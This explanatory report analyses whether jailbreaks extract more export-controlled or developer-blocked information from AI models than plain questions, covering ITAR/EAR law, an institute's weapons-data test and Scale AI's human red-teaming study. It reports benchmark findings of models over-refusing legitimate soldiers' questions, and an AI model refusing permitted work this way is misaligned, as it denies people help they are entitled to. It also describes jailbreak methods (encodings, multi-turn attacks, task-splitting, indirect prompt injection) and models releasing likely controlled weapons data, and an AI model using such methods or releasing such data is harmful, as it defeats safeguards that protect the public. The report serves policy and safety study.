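# Do jailbreaks extract more controlled information from AI models than plain questions?

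## What counts as controlled information, a plain query and a jailbreak

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give sensitive answers to technical questions. United States export law restricts who may receive design data for weapons and for many civilian goods with military uses. Separately, AI developers try to stop their models from giving out information that could help someone cause mass harm, such as methods for making biological weapons. In this report, *controlled information* means both kinds of information. A *plain query* asks for information directly, with no attempt to get around safeguards. A *jailbreak* is a prompt or conversation designed to make a model give answers that its safeguards should block.

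In late 2025 the Law Reform Institute, a US organisation that works on export controls and AI policy, reported in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that leading US models had answered plain queries with weapons data of a kind the law probably controls. The Institute also argued that a determined adversary with jailbreaks "would likely extract far more". A jailbreak works by getting past a model's refusals, so how much it adds depends on how often the model refused plain queries. It also depends on whether the extra answers are correct and contain controlled information.

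### What the law restricts

Two sets of US regulations matter most. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which apply to "defense articles" on the US Munitions List. Stony Brook University's guide for researchers, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)*, lists firearms, military vehicles, targeting systems, missiles and certain spacecraft as examples. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which deal mainly with dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military applications, such as advanced AI chips. Some nuclear technology falls under neither set of regulations. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the Energy Department is responsible for technology for producing special nuclear materials.

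Both regimes cover information as well as objects. The ITAR term is *technical data*. In the government's online text as of August 2026, eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines this as information needed to design, develop, make, assemble, operate, test, maintain, repair or modify a defence article, such as blueprints, photographs, plans and instructions. The definition separately lists classified information about defence articles, information under an invention secrecy order and software directly related to defence articles. Because classified information is listed separately, the main entry also covers unclassified information, so a repair procedure for a military radar can be technical data even if it was never classified.

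The same section excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, basic marketing information on what an article is for, and general system descriptions. An answer about a military subject is therefore not necessarily technical data. An explanation of how radar measures distance is general physics, and an account of what a missile's seeker does is probably a general system description, but the materials and tolerances for building that seeker may well be technical data. A chatbot's answer can read like an engineering document and still contain only general physics.

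In the EAR the matching term is *technology*. BIS defines it as information necessary for the "development", "production", "use", operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item, in any form from a spoken remark to a computer-aided design file. The controls are narrower than the definition. They apply to technology "required" for the development, production or use of items on the Commerce Control List, according to the rule as reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*. A note to the definition says that modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item, and that information about the modified design is technology for that new item. A model that alters a known design at a user's request may therefore produce technology that no earlier document contained, though the controls apply only if the new item is on the list.

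Both regimes treat the release of controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, under what is called the deemed export rule. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American in a Manhattan office who shares controlled biological information with a Canadian colleague, which is legally an export to Canada. Whether the sender needs a licence depends on who the recipient is and where they are. In an example from the Institute's article, a transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while the law may forbid an identical transfer to a Russian in Russia outright. Since a developer seldom knows for certain who is using a model, the relevant test for measuring what the model releases is whether the information is controlled at all.

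### Information that is already public

Developers train models largely on public text, and both regimes exempt public information. They do it on different terms.

ITAR exempts information in the "public domain". Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* gives the definition, which covers published information that is generally accessible through bookstores and newsstands, unrestricted subscriptions, second-class mailing privileges, public libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, releases that a government department has approved, and fundamental research at accredited US institutions. The list does not include simply posting information on a website.

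The EAR exemption for "published" information is looser. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology falls outside the regulations once it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. The section lists ways to publish, including posting on an open website, but only as examples. Some encryption software stays controlled even when anyone can download it, as do files that a computer-controlled machine tool or 3D printer could use directly to make the frame or receiver of certain firearms.

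A model that repeats an open web page is therefore normally outside the EAR, but its position under the ITAR may be uncertain. The Institute relies on this gap when it argues that the exemptions do not always protect model outputs, and it gives two other reasons. First, a model can combine scattered public facts into structured guidance that no publication contains, or extrapolate beyond them, and the legal definitions make no exception for information that a machine composed. Second, answering one user is not publishing to the world, so a chatbot's outputs are not in the public domain just because anyone can use it.

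The argument from private delivery closes a loophole but brings little new material under control. If a library book already contains the answer, sending that answer to one person does not make the book's contents unpublished. The synthesis argument matters more, but it is much harder to apply because somebody has to show that the assembled answer amounts to more than its published parts. Bloomfield and colleagues make the same claim about biological information, but Khawam and Schnabel both work at the Institute, so this is not an independent legal view. When the Institute wrote, neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs, so its reading was its own interpretation of the rules.

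Each classification also takes experts hours of comparing technical details with regulatory criteria, according to Just Security, and the Institute doubts that current automated systems can do this reliably. Experimenters can use software to label thousands of answers "harmful" overnight, but they have no comparably quick way to find out how many of those answers contain ITAR technical data.

### What developers choose to block

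Developers decide which information to restrict based on the harm they expect it to cause, whether or not the law restricts it. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that these frameworks tend to concentrate on a subset of risks. Of these, the ones relevant to this report are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks.

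The information that export rules control and the information that developers want their models to withhold overlap most clearly in biology. The EAR cover proprietary information on how to produce certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the ITAR cover biological agents that someone has designed or modified for military purposes. A developer would want its model to refuse to help with either. Other information falls into only one category. A published paper on a pathogen is normally free of export control, but a developer may still not want its model to summarise the methods for a stranger. A drawing of a component for a military radar may be technical data under the ITAR, but a safety framework built around mass-casualty weapons would have no particular reason to cover it. The Institute leaves open whether developers' safeguards take export classifications into account.

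Judging by harm is also difficult because the same information can serve defence and attack. Bengio and colleagues point out that an account of the weak points in a country's response to biological threats is useful both to people who would repair them and to people who would exploit them. Where a developer draws the line therefore depends on its guess about the user, and different companies can draw it in different places. A high rate of answers on a blocked topic is evidence about a company's policy, but whether it is also evidence of an export violation must be examined separately.

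### Safeguards and why they fail

The public has access only to *deployed models*, meaning models together with the safeguards around them. There are three kinds of safeguards.

Refusal training changes the model. After initial training on large amounts of text, developers train the model further on human ratings of its answers, so that it learns to be helpful and to decline dangerous requests. They then add adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly. Filters work outside the model. A separate model, called a classifier, checks the user's prompt or the draft answer and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against misuse, but note that they need extra computing power and remain vulnerable to some attacks. Access limits restrict who can use the model and how. A developer can keep a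 model private, offer it only through an app or a programming interface, or close the accounts of users whose behaviour looks malicious.

Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model and run it on their own machine, where the developer's filters and account bans don't apply. The model still has its refusal training, but users can remove that with further training, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

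The standard account of why refusal training fails comes from Wei and colleagues, who set it out in *Jailbroken* (2023). They propose two causes. They call the first *competing objectives*. A developer trains a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims can conflict in a single prompt. The conflict is visible in the quantity that training maximises. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on, it has roughly this form:

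reward from human ratings − β × (distance from the original model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text)

The weights β and γ keep the trained model close to what it was before, which preserves its fluency and knowledge. They also make safety one of several aims. An attacker can therefore write a prompt in which refusing would conflict strongly with the other aims, which makes the model more likely to answer.

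The other cause is *mismatched generalization*. Initial training covers far more languages, formats and styles than refusal training does, so a model can understand a request written in a form that its refusal training never covered. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow instructions written in a certain standard text encoding, so disguising a request that way did not work. GPT-4 was capable enough to follow them, which gave it a new weakness, because it applied fewer safeguards to them than to ordinary English. Wei and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not solve the problem, and that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. This also applies to filters, since a classifier that cannot decode a disguised request is unlikely to flag it.

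GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the main models in that work, are long out of date, and the evidence for the two causes was indirect because the researchers could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still gives almost the same explanation and applies it to combined attacks. It hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together because the combination lies outside anything in its safety training. According to Bengio and colleagues, many current models resist most of the older methods, and the success rate of attacks has been falling, though it remains relatively high. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so they tend to lag behind attackers. One crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models.

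### Two kinds of plain query

A plain query uses no tricks, but it can be one of two kinds, and most of the later evidence depends on the difference. The first is an engineering question with no stated bad purpose, such as how a certain kind of part works, what material suits it or how to calculate a dimension. The second is an openly harmful request that names the weapon or the crime. AI systems respond to the two very differently because developers aim refusal training and filters at requests that look dangerous, and an engineering question about a controlled component can look like homework.

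Research on jailbreaks mostly uses openly harmful requests, because testing an attack on a safeguard requires requests that trigger the safeguard. Wei and colleagues built their tests this way and included a control condition with no attack. When they asked plainly, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 3% of the requests in their smaller set, and Claude v1.3 to none. For each model, at least one of their 28 attacks worked on every request in that set. This large gain started from almost total refusal, so it cannot be extrapolated to questions that a model already answers when asked plainly.

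The Institute describes its queries as straightforward, and every model it tested answered some of them in at least one weapons category. If the queries were mostly engineering questions, jailbreaks could add less than figures from openly harmful requests would suggest.

A user can split a forbidden task into small, innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. Bengio and colleagues list this among the known ways to get around safeguards. In this borderline case, each message is a plain engineering question, but the user has arranged the set to avoid a refusal, so it counts as a jailbreak under the definition above. In practice, an outside observer often could not distinguish it from ordinary curiosity, and a filter that reads one message at a time has even less information to judge by.

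### Counting what an attack adds

No source supplies a common measure for comparing plain queries with attacks. The following one is this reference's own device:

**yield = a × u × c**

Here *a* is the share of requests that the model answers, *u* is the share of those answers that are correct, and *c* is the share of correct answers that contain controlled information. Their product, the yield, is the share of all requests that get a correct answer containing controlled information. In a made-up example, a model is asked 100 engineering questions and answers 90. If 60% of those answers are correct, that leaves 54. If 10% of the correct answers contain controlled information, the yield is 5.4 per 100 requests.

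Now let a jailbreak remove every refusal and change nothing else. The model answers all 100 questions, 60 answers are correct, and 6 contain controlled information. The gain is 6 divided by 5.4, or 1.11 times. In general, with a prime for the values under attack, the gain is

(a′ ÷ a) × (u′ ÷ u) × (c′ ÷ c)

Since a′ cannot exceed 1, the gain is at most 1/a whenever u and c do not rise. Even an attack with a′ = 1 leaves the user no better off if the product of u and c falls by the fraction 1 − a.

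| Share answered plainly (a) | Largest possible gain (1/a) | Fall in u × c that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.11 times | 10% |
| 0.50 | 2 times | 50% |
| 0.20 | 5 times | 80% |
| 0.05 | 20 times | 95% |

The last column matters because jailbroken models often give worse answers, a loss that researchers call the *jailbreak tax*. If a model already answers nine in ten plain questions, even a modest tax would cancel out what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. If it answers only one in twenty, an attacker could lose most of the accuracy and still get far more correct information than by asking plainly.

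The ceiling depends on u and c staying the same under attack, and there are good reasons to doubt that c does. If a model's safeguards work even moderately well, it refuses the requests whose answers would be most sensitive. In the example above, suppose that all 6 correct answers to the 10 refused questions contain controlled information, compared with a tenth of the correct answers to the other questions. The yield under attack is then 5.4 + 6 = 11.4 per hundred, which is 2.1 times the yield from plain queries and nearly double the ceiling. A model may also answer a plain query with a general system description that the ITAR exclude, and give the specific values only under attack. Both answers count towards a but they differ in c, so an experiment that reports only how often a model complied would miss the difference.

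The ratio of jailbreak yield to plain-query yield is undefined when a model refuses every plain request, as Claude v1.3 did, so only the absolute yield is informative in that case. A fair comparison also allows both methods the same number of tries. Wei and colleagues counted a request as broken if any one of 28 attacks succeeded. This represents a patient attacker fairly, but it favors jailbreaks when compared with a single plain question, which a patient user could also rephrase and ask again.

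The value of c depends on the kind of control. Tests on blocked topics use requests for information that developers withhold, so nearly every correct and complete answer counts as controlled in the developers' sense, and c is close to 1. In the legal sense, c could be close to 0 for the same answers if all of them are in a public library.

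## The Law Reform Institute's test of weapons data with plain queries

The Law Reform Institute checked whether AI models release information that export law controls by comparing the models' answers with the regulations. It had help from an expert who had worked on commodity jurisdiction (deciding whether an item falls under the ITAR) for the State Department. In this section, *controlled information* has its legal sense, which for the test means ITAR technical data.

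### The test and its result

The Institute tested publicly available frontier models, the most capable of their time, from four leading US developers. It used only plain queries, covering several categories of the US Munitions List, and assessed with the expert whether the answers would probably qualify as technical data. According to the Institute's account in Just Security, every model produced information that probably would qualify in at least one category.

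The Institute presents the result as a proof of concept. It does not name the models, and it kept the categories secret to avoid showing readers how to get around the ITAR. The radar and missile examples in its article are hypothetical. The article omits how many questions the testers asked, how many the models refused and how many answers the expert judged to be controlled, so readers cannot calculate a rate from it.

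A result of "at least one category" is compatible with very different rates of release. Suppose the test covered five categories and one model from each of four developers, which makes 20 combinations. The published result would hold whether 4 of the 20 produced controlled information, one per model, or all 20 did. The result also depends on the number of questions. If each question independently had a 5% chance of producing a controlled answer, a model asked 60 questions would give at least one such answer with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. All four models would do so about 83% of the time. These numbers are invented, but with similar ones the Institute would probably have got its result from models that seldom release controlled information.

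The Institute also did not manufacture anything to check whether the answers were correct. A specialist in export classification can recognise that an answer has the subject and level of detail of technical data, but checking whether a part made to those figures would work takes an engineer and usually a workshop. In the yield formula, the test offers some evidence that *c*, the share of answers with controlled content, is above zero, but no evidence about *u*, the share that are correct.

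The label "likely" controlled is an expert's opinion, and the State Department has not ruled on any of the answers. The hardest part of forming that opinion is deciding whether the public-domain exemption applies, and the article does not report whether the expert searched published sources for each answer.

These limitations don't undermine the Institute's basic claim, which requires only one good example per model. An experienced human classifier reviewed the models' output and thought the regulations probably covered some of it. Showing how much the models release, or how useful it would be to a foreign weapons programme, would require a much larger test.

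Such a test would be awkward to run. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that evaluators who share controlled answers with a foreign colleague may be exporting them, and that the ITAR require government authorisation for nearly every transfer of technical data to a foreign person. A first authorisation can take a month or more. They were writing about biological tests, for which the exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia are unavailable. A team working on conventional weapons might qualify for those exemptions, but it would still have to control who saw the results and could hardly publish the answers for others to check.

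### The step from plain queries to jailbreaks

The Institute argues, in only a few sentences, that a more determined adversary would probably extract far more than its testers, who obtained likely controlled information by asking plainly. It expects this because the defences in public models are weak. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, has warned that AI remains vulnerable to attack, and in a study by the company Scale AI that the article cites, professional red-teamers got past safeguards more than 70% of the time.

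This also assumes that safeguards were keeping controlled information from the testers. The article reports no refusals, and it refers only to "any safeguards that may have been designed" to stop the models from helping with these topics. If a developer has put no safeguard on a munitions topic, a plain query already gets what the model can supply, however easy safeguards are to bypass in general. Evidence that plain queries work well is therefore evidence that jailbreaks have less to add on the same questions.

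The published result does not show why a model produced nothing controlled in some category. The model may have refused, given a general description that the ITAR exclude from control, or not known the answer. A jailbreak can remove a refusal or draw out specifics, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

The limit of 1/*a* from the previous section, where *a* is the share of plainly worded requests a model answers, helps show where jailbreaks could get more answers. The table uses made-up figures for 100 questions on munitions, of which 80 are ordinary engineering and 20 touch on topics the developer guards closely.

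| Type of question | Asked | Answered plainly | Answered if a jailbreak removes every refusal | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineering | 80 | 76 | 80 | 1.05 times |
| Guarded topics | 20 | 2 | 20 | 10 times |
| All | 100 | 78 | 100 | 1.28 times |

Of the 22 extra answers, 18 come from the guarded topics. "Far more" would fairly describe what the attacker gains on those topics, but not on the rest of the list. A simple count may also understate the Institute's concern, because a developer presumably guards the topics it considers most dangerous, and those 18 answers could matter more than the other 82. But that argument depends on how sensitive a small set of answers is, and a test that found unguarded weapons data provides little evidence of how well safeguards would protect the guarded data.

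A "determined" adversary may also simply be a persistent one. The Institute warns that future models could act as on-demand consultants that revise designs and troubleshoot problems. An adversary who keeps asking questions, corrects mistakes and requests more detail may extract far more than a tester with a short list of questions, and needs no jailbreak if the model answers.

The Institute also expects frontier models to provide broader, more sensitive and more accurate information over time, because capabilities are advancing faster than safety. It cites an April 2025 remark to that effect by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. More capable models would probably give better engineering answers, but they would do so for plain queries as well as jailbreaks. The trend is a reason to worry about outputs in general, but it doesn't show whether the gap between plain queries and jailbreaks will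 widen.

### Do safeguards cover conventional weapons?

A developer's usage policy can forbid customers to work on weapons, but that rule alone does not stop a model from answering. The comparison between jailbreaks and plain questions depends on how often refusal training and filters block questions about conventional arms.

There are reasons to expect light coverage. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued that the policy debate had concentrated overwhelmingly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had neglected military uses already under way, such as surveillance and target selection, even though existing munitions lists may cover some of the data involved. They wrote about policy and did not measure refusals, and their paper is old for this field. Still, OpenAI's priorities looked similar in October 2025, when it asked the White House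 for general authorisations so that export rules would not obstruct its safety testing. As Bloomfield and colleagues describe it, the request concerned the same four classes of weapon.

Two benchmarks from 2026 measured refusals on military questions and got almost opposite results. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions that a soldier might legitimately ask. Veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote the main question set. Outright refusals reached 98.2% in the worst case, and softer deflections ranged from none to 21.3%. Models were especially likely to refuse questions related to violence, terrorism or military technology.

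*ARMOR 2025* (2026) found hardly any refusals. It tested 20 models, most of them small or since superseded, on questions about military conduct, such as when the rules of engagement permit an attack or how to handle detainees. Qwen 3 Next 80B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused the most questions, nine (1.7%).

How much a jailbreak can add depends on how often the model refuses plain questions. A model that refuses 1.7% of questions answers 98.3% of them, so removing every refusal would multiply its answers by at most 1.02. A model that refuses 98.2% answers no more than 1.8%, so removing every refusal could multiply its answers by about 56. The 98.2% rate is the highest among 34 models, so most would refuse less often, but it shows that AI models don't always answer ordinary military questions.

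Neither benchmark tested whether models release design data. The rules-of-engagement questions in *ARMOR 2025* are far from such a test, because a model can say when a soldier may fire without giving technical details about the weapon. The veterans' questions come closer, since they deal partly with military technology and the ITAR cover information for operating and maintaining a weapon as well as designing one.

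Refusals may depend mainly on how violent or criminal a request sounds, which would fit the results of all three tests. Jailbreaks would then add a lot for a soldier's question about using explosives and very little for an engineer's question about the tolerances of a guidance component, even though ITAR might control the second answer and not the first. None of the tests was designed to check this, which would require matched questions sorted by whether an export specialist considers them controlled and by whether they sound alarming or dull.

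### Why it is hard to block controlled answers

To block exactly what export law controls, a developer would need a filter that can classify each answer in the moment before the user sees it. Human experts need hours to classify one answer. At two hours each, 1,000 answers would take one expert about a working year.

Deciding whether the information is specific enough takes much of the time. The Wassenaar Arrangement sets common standards for many national control lists. Under it, Kolja Brockmann explains in a backgrounder for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), technology is controlled only if it is required to achieve or exceed the performance levels, characteristics or functions for which the list controls an item. A general explanation of how to machine a hard alloy would usually not meet that test, but the particular process that lets a part reach the listed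 performance could, even though the two explanations may use mostly the same words. Brockmann was writing about AI algorithms, training data and models, which both exporters and national authorities find difficult to classify, and for which states apply some of the criteria differently. Classifying a chatbot's answer raises the same problem, and there is far less time to do it.

The filter would then have to decide whether the answer is public. If a model reproduces a passage from a textbook, a search might show that it is. To classify a synthesis of public facts as non-public, somebody would have to be confident that the combination appears nowhere in the technical literature, which is hard to prove.

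The need for a licence depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which even a perfect reading of the text would not reveal. Just Security points out that users can falsify their location and conceal their identity. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two of its models. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone. The recipient's purpose can matter too, because what SIPRI calls catch-all controls extend to unlisted technology when the recipient intends it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo.

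Automation may help with part of this. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tested whether language models could assign items to export categories, a routine task at the Commerce Department. Its *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* reports promising early results, though the researchers wanted further tests with more realistic inputs and a wider variety of items. These results only partly answer the Law Reform Institute's doubts about automated classification, because assigning a described product to a category is a narrower task than deciding whether a paragraph about it is specific, unpublished and going to someone not permitted to receive it.

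A cruder filter could block whole subjects. The Institute rejects this because the ITAR and EAR together cover aerospace, advanced manufacturing and many other fields in which civilian engineers work, so the models would become much less useful. It adds that foreign users could turn to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which operate without comparable restrictions. The EAR let the Commerce Department relax controls when foreign suppliers offer something comparable, but only item by item.

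The Institute wants the government to set strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for broad dual-use categories, since no filter will catch everything. If developers complied, plain queries would yield less on the sensitive topics, and jailbreaks would matter more there than they do now. A higher ratio of information from jailbreaks to information from plain queries would then be a sign that the safeguards had started to work, provided that jailbreaks did not extract more in total than before.

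### Who is responsible, and is an answer an export at all?

Export liability falls on the exporter, but the regulations were not written with AI models that generate technical data for unknown users in mind. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control the sending of an item abroad. The ITAR do not explicitly define the term, but the Institute infers a similar definition from how those regulations use it. An engineer who emails drawings to an overseas plant is the exporter, or the engineer's employer is. If a user in China asks an American model for the same drawings, the user is the recipient, so the Institute concludes that the most defensible candidate for exporter is the company that built the model and provided access to it. The Institute limits this conclusion to closed models whose developer also runs the service.

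On the Institute's reading of the rules, a jailbreak would not automatically absolve the developer. Civil export violations carry strict liability, meaning that the government need not prove fault, so a company could be liable for an unauthorised export even if a user tricked its model into making one. The developer decides which safeguards to install and who can use the model, and the Institute treats that as control even when it is imperfect. Whether a user jailbroke the model or asked plainly matters a great deal for measuring safeguards, but on this reading it would do little to settle civil liability.

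The case against treating AI services as exports starts with the meaning of "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay prompted by the June order, argues that access to a model does not release its technology, because a user sees neither its parameters nor its source code. The Commerce Department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, although a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein adds that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software remotely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, a change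 that would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

These objections are strong against a rule that treats every foreign login as an export, but much weaker against the Institute's claim, which concerns the text a model returns. Harvard Law Review concedes that each output is "obviously released to a user", and Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers model outputs. An answer that contains a controlled production process could therefore be an export even if the subscription used to obtain it is not. However, both analyses deal with the EAR, while the Institute tested for ITAR data, and a court or agency might reason differently under ITAR.

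The opposite side has also used the Institute's article. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) cites it as raising significant doubts about whether export provisions were intended to cover AI models, and quotes its complaint that the frameworks are "ill-suited" to systems producing unlimited answers for anonymous users. The article does make that complaint, but it also states that existing law clearly can apply to outputs. Frazier discusses the legal argument but not the test.

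A constitutional objection could apply even if the regulations cover an answer. Mark and Scher (2025) suggest in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment may give model outputs limited protection. They focus on licensing models and classifying AI research, so they do not settle how a court would treat a weapons specification that a chatbot wrote for a foreign customer.

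## Scale AI's study of human red-teamers

The Law Reform Institute wrote in Just Security that professional red-teamers, people who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, can bypass safety defences "more than 70 percent of the time". The Institute does not name the study in that sentence, but the figure and the description of the attackers match an experiment at Scale AI, which red-teams models commercially. In August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that expert humans had beaten recent defences at rates "exceeding 70%". They presented the work that December at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

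The experiment is now dated, because the model under attack had 8 billion parameters, which was small even then, and developers have since put much more work into their safeguards. The 70% figure is also narrower than the Institute's sentence suggests. In this section, *controlled information* means what developers withhold, except where export law comes up.

### How the red-teamers worked

Li and colleagues took 240 forbidden requests, or "behaviours", from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The requests covered misinformation (54), illegal activities (53), cybercrime (52), chemical and biological harms (42), harassment and bullying (21) and a general category of harmful content (18). Only the 94 requests on cybercrime and on chemical and biological harms fall under the risks that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on. None of the six categories is munitions design, which the Institute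 studied.

The red-teamers attacked four defences. Two, representation rerouting (RR) and Cygnet, interrupt the internal processing that leads to a harmful answer. Latent adversarial training (LAT) prepares the model for attacks by disturbing its internal activity during training. DERTA trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer. Cygnet was the only closed defence, and the red-teamers reached it through an interface run by its developer, Gray Swan AI. All four were built on Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which introduced Cygnet, confirms that Cygnet was built on this model.

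Attackers worked through a chat window, as a member of the public would. They could talk to the model for as many turns as they liked and choose among three settings for how random its answers were, but they could not see inside the model or write the opening of its replies. The vast majority had tested at least three frontier language models before those models were released. A minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity at university.

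Each request went first to one red-teamer, who had 30 minutes to get a harmful answer. If the answer covered only part of the request, a second person tried without knowing anything about the first attempt. A human reviewer then checked every jailbreak that its creator rated fully successful. If the reviewer rejected it, a third person had 30 minutes to try, and a second reviewer judged the result. Finally, OpenAI's GPT-4o screened the approved jailbreaks and discarded any that it did not classify as harmful. This removed between 6% and 12% of them, depending on the defence, so the published rates are slightly conservative.

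### Results against the four defences

For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks on the three open defences. In the combined figure below, a request counts as broken if any of the six attacks worked on it. The automated figure for Cygnet comes from its developers' own tests.

| Defence | Human success rate | Best single automated attack | All automated attacks combined | Average time of a successful human attack |
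|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% | 16.5 minutes |

Human red-teamers beat the combined automated attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on the three open defences. The reported human success rate of "more than 70 percent" holds for three of the four defences, and the average over all four is about 71%. The paper was striking because humans often succeeded against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated attack, a contrast that is clearest for LAT and Cygnet. DERTA had already failed on 68.3% of requests in Scale's own automated tests, so the humans mostly confirmed a known weakness.

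The red-teamers used more than one turn in 91.62% of their successful attacks on HarmBench requests. Li and colleagues note that developers often use short, single-turn exchanges for refusal training. A long conversation would then be an example of the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described. But the red-teamers didn't have to stop after one message, so some of these attacks might also have worked in a single turn.

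The choice of interface also affected the result. Cygnet's public chat page ends the conversation when it detects harmful content, but the red-teamers used a programming interface that let them continue. They succeeded on 169 of the 240 requests before the detector fired and on another 17 only afterward. Counting those 17 would have raised the success rate to 77.5%, but Li and colleagues reported the lower number because it matched what a user of the chat page could do.

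They also warn against reading the table as a direct comparison of human and automated attacks. Two of the six automated attacks needed access to the model's internals, which the humans did not have. The humans, however, had long conversations with the model and cost orders of magnitude more. Scale also had a commercial interest in showing that human testers find what automated tests miss. But the gap for LAT and RR is so large that differences in set-up are unlikely to explain all of it.

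### Success per target and success per attempt

Scale's figure is the share of *requests* that somebody eventually broke. The Institute's phrase, "more than 70 percent of the time", sounds like the share of *attempts* that succeed, which can be much lower. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

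With p = 0.33 and three attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Three red-teamers who each fail two times out of three could therefore together break about 70% of their targets.

The true rate per person in Scale's experiment was probably higher than 33%, because a second or third person attempted a request only under certain conditions, and many requests got just one 30-minute session. The rate per message must have been far lower than the rate per person, because red-teamers could abandon a conversation and start over repeatedly within the half hour, and the published count excludes those failures. The 537 successful conversations that Scale released contain 2,912 prompts, an average of between five and six each.

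A public competition in March and April 2025 shows how much the measures can differ. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes how almost 2,000 people attacked 22 frontier models for a share of $171,800 in prizes. The models acted as agents, meaning they could use simulated tools such as a shop or a set of medical records, and the attackers tried to make them break their rules in 44 scenarios. The competition produced the 60,000 successful attacks mentioned earlier.

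| What is counted | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Single attempts (about 62,000 of 1.8 million) | 3.4% |
| User sessions | 12.7% |
| Target behaviours broken at least once on each model | 100% |

All three figures describe the same competition. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries and a 97% chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures and some targets are much harder than others, but the calculation shows how a model that resists almost every attempt can still fail on every target.

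The 12.7% figure also combines direct and indirect attacks. In a direct attack, the person chatting with the model is the attacker. In an indirect one, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or a log file. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. Someone trying to get forbidden information from a chatbot is attacking directly, and direct attacks aimed at prohibited content succeeded 4.8% of the time. That category covered malicious code, scams and copyrighted text, and the paper does not mention weapons data in it.

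Other contests counted results in other ways. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which covers a later competition on the same platform, distinguishes attempts from submissions. Participants saw the model's response before deciding whether to ask for a judgement, so a rate per submission would leave out many obvious failures. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports the share of players who solved each task.

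The rate that matters depends on the attacker's situation. Li and colleagues note that a malicious user generally wants answers to a few harmful requests rather than 240, and can spend more than half an hour or bring in more people. The rate per target is the right one for such a user, and Scale's 30-minute limit may have made it too low. The rate per attempt matters more if the developer watches for suspicious behaviour and closes accounts, because every failed attempt could get the attacker caught. Scale's red-teamers faced no such risk and had no limit on the number of queries.

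### The missing comparison with plain queries

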